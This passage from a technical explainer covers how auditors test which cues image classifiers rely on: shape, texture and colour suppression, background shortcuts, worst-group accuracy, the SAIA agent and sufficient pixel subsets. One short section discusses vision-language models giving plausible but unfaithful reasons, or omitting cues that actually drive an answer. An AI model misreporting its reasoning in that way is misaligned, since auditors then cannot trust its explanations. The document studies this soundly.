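| ConvNeXtV2, a newer CNN | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| EfficientNet, a CNN | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| ViT, a vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP ViT, trained on captioned images | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

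The standard ResNet-50 kept 80 per cent of its accuracy without texture and 83 per cent without global shape, but only 28 per cent without local shape. Burgert and colleagues concluded that CNNs are not inherently biased towards texture and rely mainly on local shape. Much of this dependence comes from training, since the same architecture kept 62 per cent without local shape when it was trained for longer and with more varied image alterations, as is now common. Modern training did not prevent the dependence in EfficientNet. Some of the alterations, such as blanking out parts of a photograph, also resemble shuffling, so part of the gain may come from training on similarly damaged pictures.

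They then suppressed two of the three cues at once and tested a ResNet-50 trained on everyday photographs. The model did best when only shape remained, worse when only texture remained, and almost failed when only colour remained.

### Medical and satellite images

Burgert and colleagues repeated the single-cue tests with ResNet-50s trained on five collections each of everyday, medical and satellite images. These collections differ in how often a guess is right, so they rescaled the score:

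$$\text{relative accuracy} = \frac{A_{\text{suppressed}} - A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{chance}}}$$

If accuracy falls from 90 to 70 per cent in a test with 10 categories, where chance is 10 per cent, the model retains 60/80, or 0.75, of its above-chance accuracy.

Models for everyday images again depended most on local shape. Removing colour substantially reduced accuracy on most of the medical collections, which makes sense where diagnosis depends on the colour of skin or stained tissue. The chest images were an exception because they were already grey. Removing texture reduced accuracy moderately on tissue slides and blood cells, but only a little on retinas and skin. Satellite models lost a lot of accuracy without texture in all five collections. They also relied on colour, but shuffling reduced their accuracy less than it did for the everyday models. Many of the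 satellite categories, such as fields and residential areas, are repeating patterns without a characteristic outline.

Earlier training also affects how much a model relies on each cue. When texture or colour was missing, satellite models that started from ImageNet weights lost up to 20 per cent less performance than those trained from scratch. An auditor therefore can't infer a satellite model's reliance from its architecture or from tests of the ImageNet model it started from.

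### New edges and easy photographs

Shuffling the squares of a picture adds a grid of false edges, which could confuse a model on their own. Burgert and colleagues tested this by copying only the boundary lines from shuffled pictures onto intact ones. The table gives the accuracy of three models with an eight-by-eight grid.

| Model | Grid lines on an intact picture | Shuffled picture |
|---|---|---|
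| ResNet-50, standard training | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 0.91 | 0.35 |

Shuffling lowered accuracy more than the lines did in every case, so false edges can't explain the whole effect, though they may explain much of it for some models. Measured from perfect accuracy, the lines alone lowered the modern ResNet-50's score about two-thirds as much as shuffling did, but ConvNeXtV2's only about a seventh as much. These fractions are upper limits on the share due to false edges, because the lines also interrupt real contours. Still, two models may have similar scores on shuffled pictures for different reasons. The control did not include people or the main experiment's six-by-six grid.

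Burgert and colleagues also used two measures of fine detail to check that shuffling leaves texture intact. Both came out at 1.000, the maximum their formulas allow. Because of this cap, the measures can detect lost detail but not added detail, such as false edges.

The choice of photographs also matters. The team mostly used those that a ResNet-50 had classified with the greatest confidence, adding others by hand for airplanes, knives and ovens. When a model classifies a photograph with high confidence, it has more evidence than it needs, so losing one cue is less likely to change the answer. Without this selection, across all 1,000 ImageNet categories, a ResNet-50 kept on average 62 per cent of its accuracy when texture was missing and 24 per cent when local shape was missing. Some of the difference from 80 per cent may arise because choosing among 1,000 categories is harder.

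Local shape still mattered more than texture for 88 per cent of the categories. The exceptions include corn, spider's webs, stone walls and zebras. The size of the effect also depends on the scoring rule. Burgert and colleagues counted an answer only if the model gave it a probability above one-half. When they accepted the model's top answer instead, the standard ResNet-50's score without local shape rose from 28 to 36 per cent.

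### Removing equal amounts of information

A larger problem is that smoothing and shuffling may not do equal damage. If shuffling removes more of the information needed to identify an object, it will reduce accuracy more than smoothing does, even in a model that relies equally on shape and texture. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put the damage on a common scale.

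They described each photograph with a fixed set of hand-designed measurements of its fine and coarse patterns, then found the combinations of these that best separated 16 categories in unaltered photographs. The ratio $J$ divides the spread between the category averages by the spread within categories. Their Semantic Degradation Index (SDI) is the share of this separation that an alteration removes:

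$$\text{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}$$

If blurring lowers $J$ from 2 to 1.2, the SDI is 0.4. Another distortion with an SDI of 0.4 would count as equally damaging, and the auditor can compare how much accuracy a model keeps under each.

Jiang and colleagues disrupted texture with Gaussian blur and shape with grid distortion, which bends the picture smoothly. At similar SDI values, all five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy from blur than from grid distortion. They concluded that these models rely more on texture than on shape under these alterations.

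Jiang and colleagues also changed the alterations, so their matching may not explain the reversed result. In a pilot test with one strength of each alteration and no matching, blur reduced accuracy more than distortion did for four of the five CNNs. ResNet-50 kept 64 per cent of its accuracy with blur and 72 per cent with distortion. Burgert and colleagues had found that Gaussian blur damages shape more than the bilateral filter does, so some of the loss that Jiang and colleagues attribute to texture may come from weaker outlines.

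The team fitted the scale to 800 photographs, each described by up to 512 numbers, and then measured the clean separation on the same photographs. With so many numbers and so few photographs, the fit can reflect chance patterns in this set, and the SDI would then count the loss of those patterns as a loss of category information. Fitting the scale on half of the photographs and measuring the separation on the other half would show how much this matters.

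The two teams do agree about colour. In the pilot test, all ten models lost the least accuracy when images were converted to greyscale, keeping between 88 and 99 per cent of it. But neither team checked that greyscale damaged the images as much as the other alterations did.

### Showing each cue by itself

Kim and colleagues proposed REFINED-BIAS as a replacement for the conflict test. It shows shape and texture in separate images. The shape images are white outlines on a black background, drawn from ten categories with distinctive forms, such as hourglass and iPod. The texture images are made by rearranging patches from inside the object, and come from ten categories with distinctive surfaces, such as strawberry and cheetah. The benchmark has 6,000 images, and people recognised 99 per cent of the shapes and 87 per cent of the textures.

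The score also gives credit for near misses. If $r_i$ is the position of the correct category in the model's ranking of all 1,000 for image $i$, the sensitivity to a cue is

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

A model that ranks the correct category first, second and hundredth in three images scores (1 + 0.5 + 0.01)/3, or about 0.50. The benchmark scores sensitivity to shape and texture separately, so unlike the old shape bias, it distinguishes a model that is good at both from one that is bad at both. Dividing shape sensitivity by the sum of shape and texture sensitivity gives a shape share, which can be compared with the old shape bias.

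| CNN | Shape bias, conflict test | Shape share, new benchmark | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 50% | 57% | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | 26% | 39% | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50 | 22% | 50% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| VGG-16 | 11% | 45% | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| BagNet, 33-pixel squares | 6% | 23% | 0.24 | 0.80 |

AlexNet ranks above ResNet-50 and VGG-16 in the conflict test but below both on the new benchmark. ResNet-50 shows a strong texture preference in the conflict test but an even balance on the new benchmark. The conflict score can also differ between trained copies of the same network. The AlexNet that Geirhos and colleagues tested had a shape bias of 43 per cent.

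Training methods also rank differently on the new benchmark. Adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist tiny alterations designed to make it fail, produced the ResNet-50s with the highest shape bias in the conflict test. On the new benchmark, one of the strongest versions scored 0.43 for shape and 0.51 for texture, both lower than an ordinary ResNet-50. A method that mixes training photographs together raised shape sensitivity to 0.83 and texture sensitivity to 0.67, although in the conflict test this model had leaned slightly more towards texture than the ordinary one.

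Kim and colleagues judged their benchmark partly by whether training methods meant to encourage reliance on shape raised the shape share. All four groups of methods raised it, whereas the conflict test gave inconsistent results. But this criterion assumes that the methods work as intended, which is one of the things a benchmark should test. The result also depends on the choice of categories, since none of the four groups showed a significant effect with categories that have neither a distinctive shape nor a distinctive texture.

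They applied the same check to Burgert and colleagues' suppression method and judged that it failed. That comparison seems unfair, because the suppression method measures reliance, and a change in preference need not affect its results.

### What an auditor can report

A conflict test supports a statement such as "when images combined a cat's outline with an elephant's skin, the model classified them as 'elephant' more often than 'cat'". The auditor should also report how often the model chose neither, and whether people could recognise both cues in the same images. The result does not show how well the model will perform on ordinary photographs in which the fur is out of focus.

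To test whether a model relies on a cue, the auditor needs a suppression test, and should name the alteration in the finding. Anyone with the model and the photographs can check the statement "This model kept 28 per cent of its accuracy after we cut photographs into 36 squares and shuffled them." To conclude that the model relies on local shape, the auditor also needs controls for false edges and for whatever else the shuffling destroyed. To conclude that it relies more on shape than on texture, the auditor would also need a fair way to equate the damage done to each. The two published attempts to do this disagree, so for now such a conclusion holds only for the alterations and photographs used in the test.

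A model can use a cue even if removing it barely reduces accuracy. In the earlier example, where an outline adds 3 to the cat logit and fur adds 2, suppose the next category has a logit of 1. Removing either cue lowers the cat logit but leaves "cat" in first place, so accuracy doesn't change. Recording the logits as well as the answers would reveal each cue's effect, and removing both cues together would show whether the answer had stayed the same only because one cue remained.

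High sensitivity on REFINED-BIAS shows that a model can recognise an hourglass from its outline alone. In a photograph, it may still rely on the glass and sand, or on the shelf that the hourglass stands on. All these scores are averages over many images, so an auditor who wants to know whether the model identified the cat behind the sofa by the outline of its ears or by its fur has to edit that photograph.

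## Learned regularities that act as implicit premises

A classifier can learn to count a food bowl as evidence of a cat, even though the bowl isn't part of the animal as its fur and outline are. This happens because training strengthens any cue that helps predict the label. Researchers have studied this most closely with backgrounds. In a standard example, a classifier that sorts birds into waterbirds and landbirds relies on the premise that a bird with water behind it is a waterbird.

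### How a background becomes evidence

Suppose the training set has 1,000 photographs, and the background matches the bird in 95 per cent of them.

| | Water background | Land background | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 475 | 25 | 500 |
| Landbirds | 25 | 475 | 500 |

Of the 500 training photographs that contain water, 475 show waterbirds and 25 show landbirds. A small change to the weights that raises the "waterbird" logit whenever water is present therefore improves the model's score on the 475 and worsens it on the 25. The training algorithm keeps making such changes until the model's confidence matches the counts. The ratio is 19 to 1, so water alone gives "waterbird" log-odds of ln 19, or about 2.94.

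Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, derives the same rule for a simplified linear model with unlimited training data. If the cues are independent within each category, and a cue agrees with the label in a share $\rho$ of the training examples, the cue contributes

$$\ln\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

to the log-odds of whichever category it points to. Suppose the visible parts of the bird agree with the label 90 per cent of the time, which makes them worth 2.20. A landbird on water then gets 2.94 − 2.20 = 0.74 in favour of "waterbird", a probability of 0.68.

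That answer is wrong for this bird, but it is the most likely to be right given the training counts. Of the 500 photographs with water, about 48 show a waterbird that looks like a landbird, and only about 23 show a landbird that looks like a landbird.

### Why a high score does not reveal the premise

Developers usually test a classifier on photographs set aside at random from the same collection, so the background also matches the bird in about 95 per cent of the test photographs. A model that uses only the background will therefore score about 95 per cent, the same as a model that uses only the bird and identifies 95 per cent of birds in either setting. In a test set with the same counts as the table, the background model gets none of the 50 mismatched photographs right, while the bird model gets 47 or 48. These photographs are too few to affect the total much, so even a model that scores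 98 per cent overall could be wrong about 20 of the 50.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) demonstrates the problem with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. A network could tell them apart by shape, by location, or by counting white pixels, because the moons were smaller. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the locations changed, so it must have learned the location rule.

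Collecting more pictures with the same layout would not have exposed this rule. Alavi makes the general point that two causal accounts can fit the same training data equally well but differ on which cue will stay reliable. To choose between them, an auditor needs information from outside the data, such as edited photographs, photographs from somewhere else, or knowledge about birds.

### Shortcuts and legitimate context

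A shortcut is a premise that fails where the model is meant to work, so the same premise can be a shortcut in one use and sound evidence in another. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate. Its accuracy was surprisingly low on scans from new hospitals. The premise would have kept working in the original hospitals as long as their rates stayed the same, although it gave doctors little information about individual patients.

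A harder case is a camera that counts birds on a lake at dusk. It records a small dark shape on the water whose outline fits a duck and a pigeon equally well. If 95 per cent of the birds on this lake are waterbirds, a model that uses the water will classify about 95 per cent of such shapes correctly, while a model that ignores the water can only guess. Using the background seems reasonable here. People also use context. According to Geirhos and colleagues, people react faster when an object appears where they expect it, but losing the context affects their answers much less than it affects networks' answers.

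Now suppose the lake's managers want to know how often landbirds come down to the water. The premise is as accurate as before, but it makes the model miss the birds they want to count, so for them it is a shortcut. Because the photographs and the weights are the same in both cases, an auditor has to know what the counts are for to decide whether the premise is legitimate.

It also matters whether a clear view of the bird can override the background. If a clear view of a pigeon counts 6 against "waterbird", the water's 2.94 won't change the answer. If training left the model with such poor bird features that a clear view counts only 2, the model will label even a clearly visible pigeon on water a waterbird. An auditor can check this by pasting clearly visible landbirds onto water.

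### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) helps explain why a model might end up with poor bird features when the bird is the better predictor. The paper separates two properties of a cue. Predictivity is how reliably the cue indicates the label in the training set, and availability is how easily a model can extract the cue from the image. The counting argument above accounts only for predictivity.

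In one study, researchers generated artificial data with two cues, each a number whose sign indicated one of two categories. The core cue was right 90 per cent of the time, and the shortcut cue was right at most that often. To make the shortcut more available, they multiplied its contribution to the input, relative to the core cue, by factors reaching 64 or more, without changing how often it was right. After training, they compared each network's reliance on the shortcut with that of the statistically best classifier, because that classifier also uses the shortcut to some extent when the two cues are correlated.

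When both cues were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the more available one. When the difference in availability was large enough, they did so even though that cue was the worse predictor. Linear models showed little of this bias, but a single non-linear hidden layer was enough to produce it, and deeper networks showed more. Hermann and colleagues give a mathematical argument, under simplifying assumptions, that the bias is absent in linear two-layer networks and present in two-layer networks that set negative values to zero.

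In images, how available a cue is to a model may depend on something as simple as size. In one experiment, a ResNet-18 was trained on pictures of a circle and a square, with each shape's colour carrying one of two cues. The larger the circle was relative to the square, the more the network relied on the circle's colour, even when that colour was the less reliable cue. In a bird photo, the background usually covers more pixels than the bird, which may be part of why models learn backgrounds so readily.

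In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) varied both properties in photographs. They laid a faint artificial texture over each image in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Each category had its own texture, and "cue precision" was the share of training photographs with the texture of their own category. They trained simple classifiers on raw pixels and on the frozen activations of several networks, then tested them on photographs with another category's texture. The table shows the percentage of these test photographs that the classifiers labelled correctly.

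| Strength of the texture | 10% precision (chance) | 75% precision | 100% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 70 | 62 | 28 |
| 0.25 | 62 | 52 | 16 |
| 0.35 | 57 | 45 | 11 |
| 0.50 | 52 | 38 | 8 |

Accuracy falls from left to right as the texture becomes more predictive, and from top to bottom as it becomes more visible. The second trend occurs partly because a more visible texture hides more of the object. In the chance column, the classifiers chose the texture's category only 3 to 6 per cent of the time, so most of the fall from 70 to 52 per cent is probably due to the texture hiding the object.

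Degrading the training images did not stop the classifiers from relying on texture. When the texture always matched in these images, accuracy was about 6 per cent on photographs where it conflicted.

The study's main hypothesis is that the precision of a cue early in training has a lasting influence. Park and colleagues tested this by training whole networks at different levels of precision and then continuing with data in which the texture was a strong predictor. Before this second stage, networks trained at 10 per cent precision labelled 31 per cent of the conflicting photographs correctly and chose the texture's category for 7 per cent. After one pass through the new data, they labelled 5 per cent correctly and chose the texture's category for 83 per cent. After 48 passes, every network chose the texture's category every time.

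In a smaller experiment with handwritten digits, the early advantage did survive one pass. A small CNN that had started at 25 per cent precision got 63 per cent of the conflicting images right, compared with 13 per cent for one that had started at 75 per cent. Together, the results are stronger evidence that precision matters than that early precision matters. They also mean that a little further training can make an audit of a model out of date.

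### Test sets with a known shortcut

Researchers measure how much damage a shortcut does by building datasets in which they control how often the cue agrees with the label. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made Waterbirds by placing photographs of birds on photographs of land or water. Most birds appear on the matching background, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

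The two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy in whichever group the model handles worst:

$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_{g}\ \frac{\text{correct answers in group } g}{\text{images in group } g}$$

Unlike average accuracy, worst-group accuracy gives a rare group as much influence as a common one. The table compares the two measures for ResNet-50s trained in different ways. The Group DRO method minimises the loss of the worst training group instead of the average loss.

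| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Ordinary, with a strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 93.8% | 6.7% |
| Group DRO, with a strong penalty on large weights | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 93.2% | 86.0% |

The two models that stopped early differ by less than one point on average and by 79 points in the worst group. The model in the first row classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, so it had fitted the exceptions while still relying on the premise. Group DRO helped most when stronger constraints prevented the model from fitting the training set perfectly. It also requires someone to label each training image with its group, which is possible only if they already know about the shortcut.

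The averages here are for the training mix of birds and backgrounds. *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) notes that the groups are imbalanced differently in the Waterbirds test set, so a plain average over the test images measures something different.

UrbanCars adds another shortcut. A model has to tell urban cars from country cars, and each image combines a car with a background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant for the city or a cow for the country (*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, 2025). There are 4,000 images of each kind of car, and the combinations of car, background and object form eight groups (*ExMap*, 2024). The two shortcuts are independent (Wang and Lu, *Inference Dynamics*, 2026), so if each agreed with the car 95 per cent of the time, only about 10 of the 4,000 urban cars would appear with both a country background and a country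 object.

When a model uses two shortcuts, removing one can expose errors caused by the other. Suppose the car's appearance contributes 2.20 and each shortcut 2.94, and consider an urban car on a country road beside a fire hydrant. The total for "urban" is 2.20 − 2.94 + 2.94 = 2.20, and the model is right because the hydrant cancels out the road. If developers retrain the model to ignore objects beside the car, the total becomes 2.20 − 2.94 = −0.74, and the model is wrong. In Alavi's linear model, removing shortcuts never lowers worst-group accuracy, but it can cause errors on a particular group that the model had classified correctly.

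ImageNet-9 extends the test to more kinds of object. It has nine broad categories, such as dog and bird, each covering several ImageNet categories, and it places objects on backgrounds that fit or contradict their category.

Worst-group accuracy can detect a failure only if the failure follows the boundaries between the chosen groups. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the rarest Waterbirds group but kept the same four groups. One existing training method, which had done slightly better than the paper's own method on the original images, then lost about 34.7 per cent of its worst-group performance.

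### When low accuracy has another cause

CounterAnimals is a collection of natural animal photographs divided into an easy set and a hard set with less typical backgrounds. Errors on the hard set can suggest that the background misled CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with written category names. *Concept Regions Matter*, by Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, examined what caused the errors in each set.

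Their method groups similar image patches into clusters. It blocks the class token from attending to each cluster in turn, measures how far the match between image and category name falls, and checks whether the clusters that matter most lie on the animal or the background. CLIP misclassified 32.1 per cent of the easy set and 46.6 per cent of the hard set, but the background drove only 6.23 per cent of the errors in the easy set and 7.26 per cent in the hard set. Background-driven errors therefore affected about 2.0 per cent of all photographs in the easy set and 3.4 per cent in the hard set, an increase that accounts for only about a tenth of the difference in accuracy. Most of the other errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. A right answer can also depend on the background, as when CLIP recognised a water ouzel, a bird of fast streams, from the water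 around it.

This analysis may underestimate the background's effect. If a jaguar's spots make "cheetah" and "jaguar" almost equally likely and the grass shifts the prediction to "cheetah", most of the influence still comes from the animal, so the method would not attribute the error to the background.

Agarwal and colleagues built a dataset, COVAR, by placing objects from 33 categories on 20 kinds of background and varying their size, viewpoint and position. For one CLIP model, changing the viewpoint lowered accuracy from 52.2 to 26.1 per cent, and shrinking the object lowered it to 25.0 per cent. The share of errors driven by the background rose from 15.6 to 33.9 per cent when the object was smaller, but only to 16.8 per cent when the viewpoint changed, so the two nearly identical drops in accuracy had different causes. The effect of size fits the finding that models rely more on cues that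 cover more pixels.

A more direct test compares two versions of the same image. For Waterbirds and UrbanCars, Wang and Lu keep the bird or car fixed, replace only the background or second object, and record how far the logit of the predicted category falls. They find that a cue's influence spreads through later layers to places where the cue never appeared.

### Searching for unknown premises

All of these tests require someone to suspect the background already. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) presents SAIA, a system that looks for premises nobody has specified. It uses a language model that can write and run code, inspect images and call other programs.

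The user gives SAIA a model and a category, such as "teddy bear". SAIA can start by retrieving the ImageNet photographs that score highest for teddy bear and describing what they have in common. It then lists attributes that might affect the score, such as a classroom setting or a particular colour. To test them, it generates new images with a text-to-image program or edits existing ones, changing one attribute while keeping the bear. It runs these images through the model, compares the scores, revises its list and repeats this until it reaches a final description.

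SAIA then checks its conclusion. A separate copy of the language model writes ten image descriptions that should produce high scores if the conclusion is right, and ten that should produce low scores. Every description includes a teddy bear, but only the first ten include the suspected attribute. If the two sets of scores are too close together, SAIA looks for what the high-scoring images share and starts another round. In the teddy bear example, SAIA first concluded that the model gave higher scores to educational settings. In the check, the highest scores went to images of a child interacting with the bear, so SAIA changed its hypothesis. Most runs stop after two to four rounds, and the limit is ten.

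To check SAIA's answers, Li and colleagues built 130 models with known premises, covering 18 kinds of attribute. Each model combines an object detector with a second program that lowers the score if a particular attribute is missing. One model detects birds but gives full scores only to birds on a beach. SAIA's descriptions predicted the models' scores better with each round, and better than descriptions from earlier systems without the self-check. When a language model compared the descriptions with the true premise, it chose SAIA's over a rival's about 60 per cent of the time; 50 per cent would mean no preference.

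SAIA did worse when a model had more than one premise. For five models that required two attributes together, such as a wooden bench on a beach, SAIA found both attributes in four cases. In the bench example, it concluded that the model responded most strongly to traditional park benches in natural settings. For five models that accepted either of two attributes, it found both in only one case. Li and colleagues suggest that SAIA stops searching once it has found one attribute. This seriously limits its use in audits, because a classifier that accepts either ears or a food bowl as evidence of a cat works much like the models that accepted either attribute.

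The team also applied SAIA to two widely used models. SAIA concluded that CLIP recognises teachers partly by the classroom, and that YOLOv8, a detector the team tested for use in driving, detects pedestrians partly by the crosswalk. The team then selected real photographs with and without these cues. The average pedestrian score was 0.49 with a crosswalk and 0.07 without one, whereas CLIP's score for teachers differed only slightly, at 0.25 with a classroom and 0.23 without. Because the photographs were not edited versions of the same scenes, pedestrians away from crosswalks may also have been smaller or harder to see.

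Some of SAIA's blind spots come from its tools. Its image generator almost always drew a man when asked for a person wearing a tie, which makes it harder to notice that a tie detector depends on men. SAIA still found this premise when the researchers skewed the generator, but it needed more rounds when the skew matched the premise. It also did worse on models with unusual premises, such as a suit detector that favours women, probably because its language model is biased toward the usual associations. The benchmark includes only premises that a person could describe in words and a program could detect, so good results are weak evidence that SAIA can find premises that have no name, such as faint pixel patterns.

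Alavi's method looks for implicit premises by comparing photographs that the model gets wrong, or is unsure about, with those it classifies correctly and most confidently. Programs caption both sets and turn the differences into possible premises, which the method tests by editing images. Because any large edit may change the logit, it compares each edit with a placebo, such as replacing one water background with another. With exact edits available for each benchmark, the method picked the right edits and did better on Waterbirds and UrbanCars than methods that use group labels. With edits it generated itself, it improved on ordinary training in five of six benchmarks but did worse than with exact edits. The method also needs some exceptions to learn from, so a collection with no landbirds on water would offer few useful mistakes.

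### Reasons that a model states

An auditor can also ask a vision-language model, which takes an image and answers in words, for its reasons. If the model identifies a duck in a photograph and cites its webbed feet, the auditor can test that premise by removing the feet and, separately, replacing the lake with a meadow. If only the meadow changes the answer, the stated reason was plausible but unfaithful. Sometimes the photograph alone shows this, because a swimming duck's feet are usually under water.

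A model can also give a true reason and omit another. The feet and the lake may both affect the answer, while the model mentions only the feet. Removing the feet would then confirm the stated reason but would not show whether the lake also matters. To find the omission, the auditor has to test cues the model didn't mention, and so needs a source of candidate cues other than the model's explanation.

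## Which parts of an image are sufficient or necessary

Removing a cue may not change a model's decision if another cue is enough to produce it. An auditor can also look for a part of the image that preserves the decision when the rest is removed. The meaning of a finding such as "these 50 pixels are enough for 'cat'" depends on how the auditor chose the pixels and what replaced the others.

### Two explanations for one answer

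A set of cues is sufficient if the model's decision stays the same when the auditor keeps those cues and removes or varies everything else in a stated way. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any one cue makes it insufficient. A cue is necessary if removing it alone changes the decision.

A toy model might answer "cat" if an image contains both ears and whiskers, or if it contains a food bowl. In a photograph with all three, the ears and whiskers are sufficient together, and the bowl is sufficient alone. Both sets are minimal, because removing any cue from a set makes it insufficient. But no single cue is necessary, because if any one is removed, the other set is still sufficient for "cat".

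An auditor who learns only that the ears and whiskers are sufficient would probably approve of the model. The explanation is correct, but it omits that the model would also answer "cat" for any kitchen with a bowl on the floor. Which sufficient set the auditor sees may depend only on the order in which the search tries the cues. A common procedure starts with all the cues and tries to drop them one at a time. If it tries the bowl first, it drops the bowl and has to keep the ears and whiskers. If it tries the ears first, it drops both the ears and the whiskers and keeps only the bowl.

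The auditor can find the bowl by working out which parts to remove to change the decision. In the toy model, these are the bowl and either the ears or the whiskers. Both combinations include the bowl because the decision stays "cat" whenever the bowl is present.

### What takes the place of removed pixels

A classifier needs a value for every pixel, so an auditor can't remove part of an image without putting something else there. The replacement can be black, grey, a blurred copy of the original or a piece of another photograph, and any of these may act as a cue. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) describes an extreme case, in which a model gives a fully masked image the same label as the photograph and the minimal sufficient set is therefore empty.

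An auditor can also test more than one replacement, requiring the decision to hold for most of the ways of filling in the rest of the image, or for all of them. These two requirements can give very different answers. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) illustrates this with a model that has 1,000 inputs, each either 0 or 1. The first input has a weight of 1,000 and every other input has a weight of 1. The model answers "yes" if the weighted sum is at least 1,250.

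Suppose all 1,000 inputs are 1. A set that guarantees a "yes" must contain the first input and 250 others, 251 in all. But if the first input stays at 1 and we set each of the other 999 by coin toss, about 500 of them will be 1, twice as many as a "yes" requires. The answer is then "yes" with a probability above 0.999999, so the first input alone is almost sufficient.

Tossing coins for the other inputs treats 0 and 1 as equally likely. If most of those inputs are usually 0 in practice, the single input will often fail. The assumption is even less realistic for images, because pixels drawn independently at random look like television static. Someone auditing the cat photograph would rather know what happens when the ears appear above a dog's body.

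### Backward selection, step by step

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, searched for small sets of pixels that keep a model's decision, which they call sufficient input subsets. They replaced every other pixel with the average colour of the image collection. Their search, backward selection, works as follows:

1. Start with the whole image and the category to which the model gives the highest probability, its confidence.
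2. Mask each remaining pixel by itself, record the confidence, and put the pixel back.
3. Permanently mask the pixel whose loss lowers the confidence least. Repeat from step 2 until every pixel is masked.
4. Restore the pixels in reverse order, beginning with the last one masked, until the confidence reaches a chosen threshold. The restored pixels are the sufficient subset.

A graded version of the toy model shows what this does. Suppose its confidence in "cat" depends on the visible cues like this:

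| Visible cues | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Ears, whiskers, bowl | 0.99 |
| Whiskers, bowl | 0.97 |
| Ears, bowl | 0.96 |
| Ears, whiskers | 0.95 |
| Bowl | 0.96 |
| Whiskers | 0.10 |

The search removes the ears first because removing them lowers the score least. With the whiskers and bowl left, removing the whiskers would lower the score by 0.01 and removing the bowl would lower it by 0.87, so the search removes the whiskers next and the bowl last. With a threshold of 0.9, it stops after restoring the bowl, which brings the score to 0.96. The ears and whiskers together would have scored 0.95 without the bowl, but the search never tests that pair after its first step.

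Carter and colleagues' full procedure can find the second set by masking the first and searching the remaining pixels. It repeats this until what remains no longer reaches the threshold. The procedure only finds sets that share no pixels. If the model had required ears and either whiskers or a bowl, masking the ears and whiskers would leave the bowl without the ears, which is not enough, so the procedure would miss the combination of ears and bowl.

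The search is also slow. A 299 by 299 image has 89,401 pixels, and masking each remaining pixel at every step takes about 4 billion runs of the model. For ImageNet, the team instead used the gradient to choose pixels and removed 100 at a time. The gradient estimates, from a single backward pass through the network, how masking each pixel would change the model's confidence. A batch of 32 images took one to two minutes. The resulting subsets are still sufficient, because the program checks them on the model, but they may be larger than necessary.

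The location of the sufficient pixels can depend on the search method. In one small network, the subsets clustered along the bottom edge of the image because of how the search broke ties, and they moved towards the centre when the team broke ties at random. The gradient version also favoured the edges on a dataset where the slower search had not. This weakens the paper's conclusion that an ImageNet model relies heavily on backgrounds, which is based on its sufficient pixels being concentrated along the borders. Carter and colleagues are right that the border pixels are enough for the model, but another search might have found equally good pixels on the object.

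### Confident answers from a few pixels

The best-known results come from CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 by 32 pixels. A ResNet-18 classified 95.2 per cent of the complete test images correctly, and still scored 94.8 per cent when it received only the 5 per cent of pixels that survived longest in backward selection, about 51 per image. Four people who saw images reduced this way classified 19.2 per cent correctly, where guessing would give 10 per cent. Their accuracy rose to 40.0 per cent with 30 per cent of the pixels and 68.2 per cent with half of them.

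On ImageNet, Inception v3 needed on average 9 per cent of an image to reach 90 per cent confidence. The average ranged by category from 1.1 per cent for bearskin hats to 40 per cent for English foxhounds. In a photograph of a pizza, the sufficient pixels were mostly on the table and the rim of the plate. In a photograph of a giant panda they included bamboo, and in one of a traffic light they were in the sky.

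Carter and colleagues named this overinterpretation, where a model finds strong evidence for a category in parts of an image that mean nothing to people. It differs from shortcuts based on cues that people can recognise, such as the water behind a bird or the panda's bamboo. The scattered pixels from CIFAR-10 mostly contain no such cue.

Other models usually misclassified the pixel subsets. A second ResNet-18, which differed from the first only in its random starting weights, classified 25.8 per cent of the first one's subsets correctly. Two other architectures classified 29.2 and 27.5 per cent correctly. A finding that certain pixels are sufficient therefore applies only to the trained model on which it was made, and an auditor would have to repeat the search after retraining.

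At the same confidence threshold, sufficient subsets were smaller for images that a model misclassified than for images it classified correctly. Averaging the outputs of several networks raised accuracy and also produced larger subsets, presumably because pixels that are sufficient for one network are rarely sufficient for the others.

### Is the evidence in the pixels or in their selection?

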